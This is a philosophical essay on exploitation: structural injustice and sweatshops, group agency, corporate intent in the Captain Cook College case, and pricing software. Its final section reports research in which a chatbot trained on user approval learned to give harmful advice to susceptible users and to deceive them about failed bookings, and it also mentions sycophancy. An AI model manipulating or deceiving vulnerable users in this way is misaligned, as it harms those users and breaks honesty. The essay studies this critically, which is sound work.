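Zwolinski (2011), in *Structural Exploitation*, discusses sweatshops, whose workers often live under unjust institutions. He accepts that this injustice matters, and in a note he warns against defending today's businesses by praising free markets, because governments so often use their power to help business and landowners at the expense of the poor. But he doesn't think such injustice usually settles whether a sweatshop exploits its workers, or gives the firms involved a special responsibility.

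In one of his cases, a traveller gets stranded through her own poor planning and pays her rescuer an extortionate price. The rescuer exploits her even though nobody had wronged her before he arrived, so exploitation doesn't require background injustice. In the other, a contractor charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack. He gains from the crime but doesn't exploit the owner, so gaining from an injustice isn't enough for exploitation.

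The first case is a problem for Steiner, and adding a second traveller makes it worse. Suppose a man is stranded beside her because a thief drained his fuel tank, and the rescuer charges each of them $1,000. Steiner must say that the rescuer exploits only the man, which seems strange.

The contractor's case proves less, because he charges the normal price and one fire doesn't change what builders normally charge. The owner pays what she would have paid if lightning had struck the house. Now suppose a government drives farmers off their land, thousands of them look for factory work, and the usual wage falls from $6 a day to $4. An employer who pays $4 is also paying the normal rate, but his workers get $2 a day less because of the evictions. The contractor's case shows only that people can innocently profit from an injustice that doesn't affect the terms of their deal.

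Zwolinski could answer with a neighbouring country where a drought, rather than the government, has driven the farmers off the land and the usual wage has fallen by the same $2. Employers in both countries offer the same pay to people in the same need, so if one exploits his workers, the other seems to as well. The evicted farmers have an extra complaint, but it seems to be against their government.

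Sceptics also compare sweatshops with firms that do nothing for the poor. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) discusses what Wertheimer called the Nonworseness Claim, that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no deal at all. Few people blame a firm just because it has never hired anyone in a poor country. If the claim is true, a firm that hires people there on bad terms can't have done anything worse, whatever made them poor.

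### Who gains from a bad system?

The requirement that exploiters gain raises a separate problem for the view that a system can exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system can make people vulnerable without profiting from it. Many poor countries, for example, set up export zones and attract foreign firms partly by not enforcing normal labour law there. Factory owners save money, foreign brands get cheaper shirts, and the government may collect some tax. These gains all go to the owners, the brands and the government, and the system itself gains nothing further.

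Some nineteenth-century writers, including the French economists Charles Comte and Jean-Baptiste Say, described the state as a means of exploitation. They contrasted people who made useful things with people who lived off taxes and tariffs, such as officials and soldiers. An exploitative state is easier to understand than an exploitative market, because a government makes decisions and has a budget. If it taxes farmers to build itself a palace, it can exploit them much as a company could. But then the government is just a very large ordinary exploiter, and we still have no example of a set of rules that exploits anyone.

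A defender of the term can reply that rules can be exploitative in the way a road can be dangerous, because they regularly let some people gain unfairly from others. The encyclopedia entry suggests that people usually have particular dealings in mind when they talk about exploitation, but accepts that a theory like Roemer's, which identifies who is exploited but not by whom, can still be useful for criticising a society. It would be a mistake to switch between the two meanings, for instance by concluding from Roemer's test that some owner treats the lone farmer the way the traveller with the water treats the hiker. So far, sceptics and defenders could agree on all the facts and disagree only about how to use the word.

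### Complicity

On another view, from the philosopher Erik Malmqvist, profiting from injustice is wrong because it makes people complicit in it. Suppose I buy stolen phones from a thief every week at a price he is happy with. The objection is that my money keeps him stealing, not that I underpay him. Similarly, a firm that hires people whose government has crushed their unions may give the government a reason to keep doing so, even if the firm pays fairly.

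This fits both of Zwolinski's cases. The contractor isn't complicit in the arson, because rebuilding the house doesn't lead to more fires. The traveller's rescuer exploits her, but there is no earlier injustice for him to be complicit in. We can therefore keep Zwolinski's narrow idea of exploitation and still say that many people who gain from injustice do something wrong.

In his notes, Zwolinski discusses a harder case, which he credits to Wertheimer. A pimp forces a woman to sell sex, and a client hires her. If nobody ever hired her, the pimp would probably have no reason to force her, so the client is partly responsible for her situation. But now that the pimp has forced her, he may treat her even worse if she has no clients, so she may really want someone to hire her. The client could say that refusing to hire her would only hurt her, and a sweatshop employer could similarly say that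 leaving the country would only hurt the workers. The client's excuse is weak, partly because he could help her in other ways, such as going to the police. An employer also has options besides staying or leaving, such as asking the government to allow unions.

The concept of complicity can't always replace that of exploitation, however. People can be complicit without gaining anything, like an official who enforces a ban on unions because it is his job. We also don't usually call someone an accomplice if he had no way of knowing about the wrong. The innocent Red at Steiner's auction isn't the thief's accomplice, so complicity can't explain what might be wrong with Red's gain. And when one small employer's conduct makes no difference to what a government does, it isn't clear that she contributes to the injustice.

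### Firms that shape the background

Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, object that Zwolinski and many of his opponents treat unjust conditions as fixed and ask how people should deal with each other under them. Wenner and Gray quote an earlier article in which Zwolinski says he is holding poverty and global inequality constant to work out what to do about sweatshops "in the meantime". They call this approach static non-ideal theory. It is non-ideal because it concerns a world in which people don't always act justly, and static because it doesn't ask how to make that world more just.

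Joseph Millum argues that a firm may have a duty to help reform unjust institutions, but would have that duty even if it never dealt with the people who suffer under them. If so, the duty doesn't determine what the firm should pay its workers, which is a reason to keep these questions separate.

Wenner and Gray reply that this overlooks what firms do to create the conditions they bargain in. They call it "stage setting" when a stronger party uses injustice to protect its bargaining position. Their simplest example is a man who steals something a woman needs and then offers to sell her some of it at the market price. She is better off if she accepts, and the price would be fair in an ordinary sale, but he owes her the goods. In a less direct example, someone uses his influence with lawmakers to block protections that would have helped the weaker party bargain for more.

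Wenner and Gray argue that multinational companies do this too. When China was preparing a new labour contract law, the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai and the US-China Business Council warned that the proposed reforms would be "prohibitively expensive" and would damage foreign investment. The final law protected workers less than the earlier draft. Drug companies likewise promoted TRIPS, an international agreement that requires World Trade Organization members to recognise strong patents on medicines. Many medicines became more expensive as a result. People in poorer countries often join drug trials partly to get healthcare, so Wenner and Gray think the agreement has made it easier to recruit them while offering them little.

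We can adapt the contractor's case to make the same point. Suppose he had spent years campaigning to close the town's fire station because fires brought him work. He still charges the normal price, but the owner of the burnt house now has a complaint against him.

This is a good answer to the Nonworseness Claim. The claim is plausible only if the firm was free to stay away and had done nothing to the people it might hire. A firm that helped weaken their unions already owes them something, whether or not it offers them a job. Brian Berkey rejects the claim's starting point more generally, since he thinks multinationals have positive duties to the global poor.

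Wenner and Gray's argument gives weaker support to the claim that structures exploit. They say they aren't offering a theory of exploitation, and most of their examples have identifiable culprits who acted on purpose. A company that lobbies against labour laws and then hires workers at low wages is like someone who digs a pit and then profits from rescuing the person who falls in. We can condemn both without the idea of a structural exploiter.

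Firms can also help create unjust background conditions without meaning to. Governments know that companies consider taxes and regulations when they decide where to invest, so they may weaken labour protections before anyone asks. A company that chooses the cheapest site each time adds to the pressure on governments, as do hundreds of others. None of them needs to want weaker protections, or even to have thought about them. This is much closer to the processes that Young describes.

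The criticism also applies to some critics of sweatshops. In 2008, Jeremy Snyder proposed that employers should pay as close to a living wage as they can while still having a reason to hire people in poor countries. Suppose a living wage is $8 a day, but a clothing brand would move its orders abroad if it had to pay more than $5. By Snyder's test, $5 is enough. But the brand can threaten to leave only because wages are low elsewhere. If it has also lobbied against higher wages there, it has helped set the standard by which we are judging it.

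Zwolinski would probably say that someone still has to decide today whether to buy from the factory. Wenner and Gray accept that sweatshop owners may have little choice, because the brands dictate their contracts. They say that even then we have to consider an owner's part in keeping the injustice going, though other considerations may outweigh it. But they don't claim to fully explain how to do this. The question of what to do in the meantime is still worth asking, provided we don't treat a company that has shaped its workers' options as if it had merely come across them.

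### Duties that depend on connections

*Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) makes the related objection that philosophers who define exploitation as a feature of single transactions leave structural injustice out of their explanation of why it is wrong. It works towards an account of systemic exploitation instead.

Snyder (2024), in *Exploitation without Fairness*, connects unjust conditions to individual conduct in another way. He notices that when journalists and academics complain about exploitation, the victims are often very poor or have suffered some injustice. Theories based on unfair prices have trouble explaining this. A millionaire who sells his yacht for too little may get an unfair deal, but he isn't the kind of victim these complaints are usually about.

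Snyder thinks we all have a duty to help people in need and a political responsibility to promote just institutions. Our connections with particular people and institutions make these very general obligations more specific. Someone exploits others if he neglects these obligations for his own benefit. The traveller's rescuer does this if finding her gives him a specific duty to help her and he uses her need to make money instead. The contractor apparently doesn't, at least if the homeowner can pay and still have enough to live on.

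On this account, an employer could also exploit his workers by opposing fair labour laws in order to protect his profits. So background injustice matters only because it affects what particular people ought to do. This seems to me the most promising way to join the two levels, because it explains why a rescuer and a lobbyist might both be exploiters.

But the account may be too broad. Suppose a nurse takes an extra shift instead of going to a meeting about garment workers' rights. She has put her own benefit ahead of a political responsibility, but it would be odd to say that she exploits garment workers, even if she is wearing a shirt they made. Snyder could say that her connection to them is too weak, or that she may choose which causes to support. He would then have to say how strong a connection must be before neglecting the responsibility counts as exploitation.

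### One shirt factory

Suppose 400 people sew shirts for $4 a day in an export zone where the government bans unions. They would earn $3 on nearby farms. A local man owns the factory, and a foreign brand that lobbied for the ban buys all the shirts. We can see how much depends on the label "exploitation" by asking who should do what without using the word.

Young would say that the ban is part of an unjust structure, and Zwolinski, who warns about governments that help business at the expense of the poor, has no reason to defend it. If they agree that the government should lift it, it makes little difference whether we call the ban exploitative or an unjust law that helps firms exploit people.

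If the remaining question is what "exploitation" ordinarily means, the sceptics have some evidence. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) reports research in which people on the left and right agreed that exploitation is one party's unjust use of power to gain at another's expense. The researchers think this vindicates the left's structural critique of the economy. But the definition requires a party that uses power, and the brand fits that description much better than a market does.

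A disagreement about the minimum wage would remain. Zwolinski has opposed both new labour standards and stricter enforcement of existing ones in poor countries, because they make workers more expensive and firms may go elsewhere. With a minimum wage of $5, each worker who kept her job would gain $1 a day, and each worker who had to go back to farming would lose $1 a day. So the workers' total income would rise if fewer than 200 of them lost their jobs. To know whether that is likely, we would need evidence about the shirt trade, not a definition of exploitation. Wenner and Gray's argument suggests looking at neighbouring countries as well, since the brand would have less reason to leave if they had the same minimum wage.

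People would still disagree about what the brand owes. Zwolinski doubts that taking part in an unjust structure gives anyone a special responsibility to change it. He points out that a junior clerk at a multinational takes part but has no power, while a rich or influential person elsewhere may have power without taking part. Young would say that the clerk shares the responsibility but could do less about it. But the brand both takes part and has power, which it has already used against the workers. Zwolinski says only that background injustice doesn't *typically* create special responsibilities, so he could treat this brand as an exception. He notes that a deal between a company and a government might violate workers' rights and still leave them better off overall, which makes it harder to decide how much to blame the company.

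The difference is clearest if the brand cancels its orders and leaves. If it never had a special duty to these workers, it owes them nothing more, even though they are back on $3 a day. But suppose that, without the ban, a union would have won them $5 a day. Over five years of 300 working days, the ban has cost each of them $1,500, or $600,000 for all 400. Someone who thinks the brand helped cause that loss will say it should compensate them for at least part of it, whether it stays or leaves. Malmqvist's idea of complicity would support this, as would Wenner and Gray's argument, and neither depends on the claim that the export zone exploits anyone.

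Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that cancelling an exploitative deal or sharing out the gain isn't enough, because exploitation also damages relations between people. If that is right, the brand may owe the workers an apology as well as money. This is a practical reason to look for an exploiter where there is one, since a labour market can't apologise.

The label matters most for people who gain without dealing with the workers or lobbying anyone, such as the brand's customers. Hartsock and Roark (2019), in *Exploitation without Exchange*, define exploitation by the benefits one person enjoys at another's expense, and develop the idea from the example of people who buy cheap sweatshop goods. On this definition, a customer who saves 50 cents on a shirt could be exploiting a worker she has never heard of. Zwolinski would presumably say that the customer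 has only been lucky. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle whether the customer may keep the 50 cents.

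## Companies that exploit through policies no employee intended

Unlike a labour market, a company can apologise and repay people. It also makes decisions, so it may be what Ferguson calls a group agent. But many people contribute to its decisions, and a sales policy may take unfair advantage of customers even if nobody who worked on it wanted that. We then need to know whether the company itself can be the exploiter, and what it would mean for a company to intend or know something.

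### A committee that overrules all its members

The best-known argument that a group can be an agent in its own right comes from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and starts from a problem about voting.

Suppose a phone company's sales committee is considering a protection plan that costs $6 a month. The order form would add it to every order unless the customer unticks a box. Under the company's rules, the committee must adopt the plan if separate majority votes find that it would be profitable, that it would be lawful, and that customers who don't want it would be likely to notice the box.

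Ana thinks the plan will lose money because nearly everyone will untick the box. Ben thinks plenty of people will want the plan but doubts it is lawful. Cal thinks the plan is lawful and will make money only because many customers won't notice the box.

| | Profitable? | Lawful? | Will customers notice? | Own view of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
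| Cal | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |

The plan passes each test by two votes to one, so the company adopts it, although all three members oppose it. Suppose Cal was right. Of 10,000 new customers, 1,500 pay for the plan without knowing they have it, and hardly anyone else keeps it. The company takes $108,000 a year from those 1,500 customers because they misread a form.

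The committee could have avoided this by voting on the plan directly. But then it would have rejected the plan while accepting that it passed all three tests and that any plan passing them goes ahead. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that gives every member equal weight and treats every question the same way can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these, whatever the members think. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that we can't learn what such a group believes by polling its members on each question, and that we should treat the group as an agent if it keeps its views consistent and acts on them.

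Three people at one table would probably notice what they were doing and stop. Employees of a large company can miss it more easily, because accountants answer the first question, lawyers the second and market researchers the third, and nobody has to judge the whole plan. It may also be hard to hold whoever wrote the rules responsible for the result, since the rules look quite careful and their author may have left years ago. Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, accept that corporations can exploit people if group agents of this kind exist, though Szigeti has expressed doubts that they do.

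The phone company's official view is that customers will notice the box, so it doesn't believe it is wronging them. It might still count as an exploiter under Ferguson's definition, which also covers people who are at fault for not knowing. Cal had warned the committee, and a trial with fifty customers would have shown he was right.

The company's later decisions also matter. Suppose every year it keeps the products that make money and drops the rest. It keeps the plan because customers are confused, and would drop it if they all noticed the box. This makes the company much like the landlord whose tenant can't move, even if no employee ever looks at who is paying for the plan.

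### Whose mind is the company's?

Courts often have to decide what a company knew or intended, because many laws apply only to people who acted knowingly or on purpose. The traditional method is to find a person whose mind counts as the company's. According to Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, English law has concentrated on whose acts or knowledge should count this way. The reason, according to an article in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, is that a company has no mind and can think and act only through human beings. Edelman writes in *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023) that a court can attribute an employee's act and state of mind to the company whether or not the employee is personally liable.

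This works well when a director orders something dishonest, but badly for the phone company. If Cal's mind counts as the company's, the company knew that customers would be confused, but only because one person tried to prevent it. If Ana's counts, the company did not know. The method also favours companies whose senior staff don't ask questions.

Another method is to add up what different employees know. American lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine and associate it with a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, which failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. In the phone company, call-centre staff know that many callers have never heard of the plan. The billing department knows that 1,500 customers pay every month and never make a claim, and a web designer knows that the box on the form is ticked in advance. Together, these facts show that the company is charging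 people for something they didn't mean to buy.

But if nobody has put the facts together, nobody can act on them. It may be more accurate to say that the company was negligent because it should have known. Adding up employees' aims is even less useful for showing intent. The designer wants a short form and the billing clerks want accurate bills, and combining these aims doesn't produce an aim to overcharge anyone.

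In *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022), the legal scholar Elise Bant proposes a model called systems intentionality, in which a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. An article published by ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, compares these systems to a recipe. If we watch someone follow a cake recipe, we can tell that he means to make a cake and knows what flour is, without reading his mind. Companies need systems even more than cooks need recipes, because their staff keep changing.

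Suppose the phone company tries leaving the box unticked for a month, sales of the plan fall by 90%, and it goes back to the old form. Even if nobody said why, it is hard to explain the decision except as a way of getting money from people who don't look at the box.

With this method, we can attribute intent too easily if we look only at a system's effects. A form may be confusing because someone wanted to fit it on one page, and a company that profits a little from the confusion for a few months hasn't shown that it wants customers to be confused. We have better evidence of intent if the company keeps the form after learning that it confuses customers, or if it would have no reason to use the form once customers understood it.

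Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, holds that a company's systems embody its state of mind as well as reveal it. A cook's recipe is evidence of what he intends, but his intention is separate from the recipe, and we could be wrong about it. If a company's intention is its system, saying that it intended to profit from confusion may tell us little more than that it ran a system suited to doing so. That may be enough for a court, but it is less clear that it is enough for philosophers who think that intending to use someone's weakness is a wrong in addition to the gain.

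### Captain Cook College

The High Court of Australia brought Bant's idea into Australian law in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas in subjects such as business and project management for 13,000 to 20,000 Australian dollars.

Under a loan scheme, the government paid students' fees directly to the College, and each student owed the government that amount plus a 20% loan fee. Students had to repay the debt through the tax system once they earned more than about $54,000 a year. They could withdraw for free until a deadline called the census date, two weeks after a unit of study began. In 2012, the government widened the scheme to reach people who rarely took such courses, including disabled people, people in remote areas and people whose first language wasn't English.

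The College was paid for every student who stayed enrolled past the census date, whether or not the student learned anything. It found its students mainly through sales agents, who earned 20% of the fee for each student who stayed past that date. The obvious risks were that agents might mislead people about the debt, or sign up people who couldn't read well enough for the course or had no computer.

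At first the College had two safeguards. About 48 hours after someone applied, when the agent was no longer there, a staff member phoned to check that they understood the debt and could do the course. The College also withdrew students before the census date if they hadn't logged in during the first weeks and couldn't be reached.

From April 2015, enrolments fell. Agents complained that the College's process was "convoluted and difficult", and they took students to other colleges. On 7 September, the College changed both safeguards. Agents could now start the checking call themselves while they were still with the applicant, and the College stopped withdrawing students it couldn't reach.

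| | About 10 months before | About 3 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those in which the student never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those in which the student didn't finish the course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees the College claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

About 5,200 of the later enrolments therefore passed the census date although the student never logged in. The College kept $46.1 million for them, an average of about $8,800 each, and the loan fee raised the average debt to about $10,600. Some of these students presumably never earned enough to have to repay it, so taxpayers bore part of the loss.

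The College stopped enrolling students on 18 December 2015 because the government had capped its loans for the next year. It continued claiming fees until September 2016 for students it had already enrolled.

### What the managers knew

The College's managers could see what was likely to happen. Senate inquiries and newspapers had reported abuses across the industry. The College recorded more than 200 complaints about agents between 2014 and 2016. By May 2015 it knew that about half the students its agents recruited were leaving before the census date, mostly because the College withdrew them.

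The College had also seen what happened without the safeguards at another firm, Sero, which ran an online campus for it and didn't withdraw unreachable students. An investigation in late 2014 found that about 85% of Sero's students who passed the census date had never logged in. In August 2015, the College's corporate services manager wrote to its chief executive stressing that both safeguards should stay.

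Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the College's parent company, Site, and usually chaired the College's advisory board. He had taken part in a discussion of the Sero findings. He oversaw the changes but didn't design them. He chose not to give evidence at the trial.

The College pointed to the precautions it had kept, including agent training, contracts that required honest selling and a register of complaints. The appeal court below the High Court said that these weren't enough to protect students, and that there was no evidence that any of the College's officers believed the precautions worked.

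### What the judges said about intention

Australian consumer law forbids companies to act unconscionably, which roughly means acting so far outside accepted commercial behaviour that it offends conscience. The College argued that it hadn't broken this law because it never intended its agents to mislead anyone. On 14 August 2024, the High Court of Australia rejected the argument and dismissed the appeals.

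Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that a court may take account of a foreseeable increase in the risk of misconduct even if nobody intended the misconduct. They accepted that intending agents to cheat people really differs from intending to keep more students past the census date while knowing that agents are cheating. But they held that the College took advantage of the students either way. In this respect, the College resembles Ferguson's regional shopkeeper.

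They treated Wills similarly. He had to know the facts that made the College's conduct unconscionable, but not that it was unconscionable. The law requires less here than Ferguson's definition does. A manager who sincerely thought the new process was fair could still be liable, whether or not he should have known better.

Justice Gordon discussed in more detail how a company can have a state of mind. "Corporations 'think' and act through systems," she wrote, citing Bant. She said that knowledge is often implicit in a system. For example, a predatory business may be profitable only if it succeeds in exploiting vulnerable customers. Evidence of a system's purpose can include staff scripts, pay and promotion rules, complaint procedures, the default settings of automated programs and patterns of harm to a particular group of customers. To make more money, the College had removed safeguards that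 it knew protected students, and she inferred from this design that it had done so intentionally.

According to Bant, Justice Edelman separately held that a court can establish a company's state of mind from its systems, without finding a responsible individual whose mind it can attribute to the company. It is uncertain how many judges agreed. Cheong says Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's approach, while Bant calls this only arguable and describes the court's endorsement of her model as partial. Gageler and Jagot didn't rely on it.

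The case only partly tests the model, because the College's managers knew about the risks and removed the safeguards anyway. A court could have reached the same verdict by attributing the managers' state of mind to the College. The phone company would be a harder test, since nobody there both foresaw the confusion and wanted the plan.

The College's reasons also mattered. The trial judge said the situation would have been quite different if the College had been trying to protect people from agents and had misjudged how to do it. The same figures for logins and unfinished courses would then have shown a failure rather than a plan. So even when we look for intent in a system, we may need to know why people set it up, which often means looking at emails, minutes and individual managers.

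### When there is no company to blame

Many harmful arrangements don't involve a group agent. The five glove-makers who cut their sewers' pay never held a meeting, and the colleges that sold government-funded diplomas were competitors. Captain Cook College dropped its safeguards partly because recruitment agents could take their students elsewhere. If every college did the same for that reason, together they would do much more harm than any of them could alone, but the industry had no policy from which anyone could infer an intention.

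Bant's method would not find an intention in a market, although a market also has stable patterns that reward some kinds of conduct. Those patterns come from what many firms do, and no firm can change them by deciding to, whereas a company adopts its own systems and can drop them. The loan scheme is closer to a company's system, because a government designed it. But the government's aim was to get more people into education, and the abuse was a defect in the scheme.

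The trial judge didn't accept competition as an excuse. He said that other colleges' abuse of a badly designed scheme wouldn't make this College's conduct acceptable.

Another worry is that blaming the company lets its managers escape responsibility. They could blame the system and leave the company to pay the fine. By 2025, the College was in administration, an insolvency procedure, so a fine might have come mainly out of money that would otherwise have gone to its creditors.

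Blaming the company needn't have this effect. The High Court held the College and Wills liable, and it also held Site liable because Wills's knowledge and conduct counted as Site's. Level 27 Chambers' *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2025), a barristers' summary of the later penalty judgment, reports that the Federal Court of Australia ordered Wills to pay $400,000 and disqualified him for three years.

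The danger is greater when the managers know less than Wills did. If a court can find the company's intention in its systems, prosecutors have less reason to find out which employee knew what. But if nobody could blame the phone company, people could avoid blame by splitting every decision into small questions and giving each one to a different department. List and Pettit use a similar argument for holding groups responsible. That argument is a good reason to make companies pay, but it doesn't by itself show that they have minds.

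### Partners and beneficiaries

People outside a company can also take part in what it does without forming a single agent with it. Malmqvist and Szigeti return to the elderly man who pays a migrant woman very little for housework, add a son to the example, and compare three versions of it.

In one version, the father saves money on the housework and unexpectedly gives some of it to his son, who doesn't know where it came from. In another, the son keeps demanding money, and when his father says that running the house costs too much, the son tells him to cut his costs. The father hires the woman to save money, and the son takes the money knowing how his father saved it. In the last version, the son lives at home. He finds the woman, interprets for his father, enjoys her cooking and wants the arrangement to continue.

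Malmqvist and Szigeti think only the son who lives at home is an exploiter alongside his father. The demanding son is to blame for encouraging the exploitation and profiting from it, but he doesn't set the woman's pay, and he wouldn't mind if his father found the money by giving up a weekend trip. The son who receives the gift is innocent, at least until he learns about the exploitation.

To explain the difference, they use the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of acting together. Two people act together if each intends that they do something jointly and intends the other's part in it, each adjusts to what the other does, and all this is common knowledge between them. The father and the son at home meet these conditions. They needn't think of what they are doing as exploitation, as long as it is exploitation.

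On this account, the College and its sales agencies look like joint exploiters. According to the appeal court, the College changed its process in consultation with its agents, to placate them. Both wanted more students to pass the census date, and each adjusted to the other. The College removed obstacles, and the agents sent more students. An honest agent who earned his commission without knowing about the changes wouldn't be a joint exploiter. A shareholder of Site who pressed for higher profits, knowing how the College made them, would be like the demanding son.

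Bant takes another approach to parent companies. She argues that a corporate group often operates as one coordinated system, which typically shows the parent's state of mind. We can then hold the parent responsible for its own conduct while still treating the subsidiary as a separate company.

Malmqvist and Szigeti's distinctions also affect what people owe. The demanding son should give up the money and probably pass it on to the woman. The son at home should do more, by helping his father put things right and apologising for what they did together, not just for his own part. He won't necessarily have to pay more, since the demanding son received cash and he didn't. When an exploiter has no money left, as may happen with an insolvent college, its partners' duties become especially important to the victims.

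Theories of joint action don't easily cover the phone company's committee. Ana, Ben and Cal intend to decide together, but none of them intends the company to sell the plan, so they aren't joint exploiters on Bratman's account when they vote. Malmqvist and Szigeti also discuss Christopher Kutz's looser theory, on which people act together if they knowingly contribute to an end whose description they share, even if they dislike that end. By that standard, the three become joint exploiters once they start carrying out the decision. Ben approves the form, Ana reports the sales, and Cal, who had warned everyone, answers the complaints. Their excuse was reasonably good when they voted, but it gets weaker each month they keep selling the plan.

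## What happens when software is trained to gain from people's responses

The phone company kept selling its protection plan because the plan made money, and nobody there had to work out why it did. Software can repeat that kind of choice thousands of times a day. An optimising system adjusts its behaviour to raise a measured quantity, such as revenue or user approval, and in doing so it can learn to treat people differently because of a weakness that nobody has described to it.

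### One filter, two prices

Suppose an online shop sells a water filter in two districts, and software sets the price at either $20 or $40, solely to maximize revenue per visitor. Northside has several hardware shops that stock the same filter. Southside has bad tap water, its last hardware shop has closed, and no other seller delivers there. The software begins by showing each price to 500 visitors in each district.

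| | Share who buy at $20 | Share who buy at $40 | Revenue per visitor at $20 | Revenue per visitor at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 95% | 20% | $19 | $8 |
| Southside | 95% | 90% | $19 | $36 |

From then on, the software shows each district the price that earned more there, which is $20 in Northside and $40 in Southside. For each visit it records only the district, the price and whether the visitor bought. It has no variable for being trapped, but it charges Southside more because people without alternatives keep buying at $40. Of every 1,000 visitors from Southside, 900 buy, and together they pay $18,000 more than they would at Northside's price.

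The software would set the same prices if Southside were a rich district whose residents didn't bother to shop around. Most people would judge the two situations very differently, but the sales records would be identical. To tell them apart, the shop's owner would have to visit Southside or ask someone who lives there.

If another seller starts delivering to Southside, sales at $40 drop sharply, revenue falls to $8 a visitor, and the software goes back to $20. So the price depends on the residents' lack of alternatives, just as the landlord's rent depended on his tenant's.

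Now suppose the owner hears complaints and removes the district from the software's data. If the districts send equal numbers of visitors, a price of $20 earns $19 per visitor and a price of $40 earns an average of $22, so the software charges everyone $40. Southside pays as much as before, and 80% of Northside's visitors leave without buying. If the software still has other data that differs between the districts, such as the time of day people shop, it may be able to use that to charge them different prices again.

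### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

The language models behind chatbots can learn to sort people in much the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already refused most harmful requests. They had it talk to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 as those users would. They then trained it on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process, without ever instructing the model to manipulate anyone.

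In one setting, users talked about temptations such as gambling, drinking and theft. The researchers set up some users to give high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were set up this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave everyone else sensible advice. In one conversation, a trained chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling her pharmacy's medicine would be "more like a temporary loan".

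The susceptible users' profiles mentioned traits such as being easily led, so the chatbot had a description of the weakness. In a follow-up, half the users were susceptible, and the profiles differed only in that the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful. Favourite colour, like the district in the shop example, has nothing to do with weakness but happens to correlate with it.

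In another version, all users had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot could learn about them only from their replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Some of the obvious remedies didn't work well. In one test, the harmful behaviour remained even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot booked tickets through a system that always failed, this filter led it to learn to talk people out of booking instead of falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

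When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They warn that this written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so we can't infer an intention from it.

No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that training can find a susceptible minority if there is one, but not how large that minority is. The chatbot gained only a higher score, whereas a company that trained a product this way would presumably gain better ratings and more use. The model is also old and small by today's standards, although the researchers got similar results with the larger Gemma-2 models.

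The worry about approval ratings has since extended to commercial products. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a disclosure by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, about sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, as a risk of learning from their feedback. Sycophancy is a cruder fault than the one in the experiment, since a chatbot can flatter everyone without singling anyone out.

### When one side has the better bargainer

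In most later bargaining experiments, researchers ask existing language models to get a good price, without training them on the task, and see who gets the better deal.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers told each agent to get the best price it could, but didn't tell it to look for weak opponents. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers paid about 14% less when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and GPT-3.5 paid about 2% more when it was the buyer. Because the goods included property, the average payment was over $1.4 million, so the extra 2% came to almost $30,000.

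Many buying agents also stated their budget as soon as the seller asked, although their instructions said not to reveal it unless necessary. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, even when it was above the list price, and buyers accepted. The losses would fall on the buying agent's owner, who might know nothing about the conversation. But the comparison between strong and weak models covers only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and all the buyers and sellers were software.

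For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 to trade real belongings. A Claude agent interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without checking back. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one all-Opus run led to actual exchanges, 186 of them, worth just over $4,000 in total.

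For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Someone who sold one thing and bought another through Haiku would be about $5 worse off than through Opus, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

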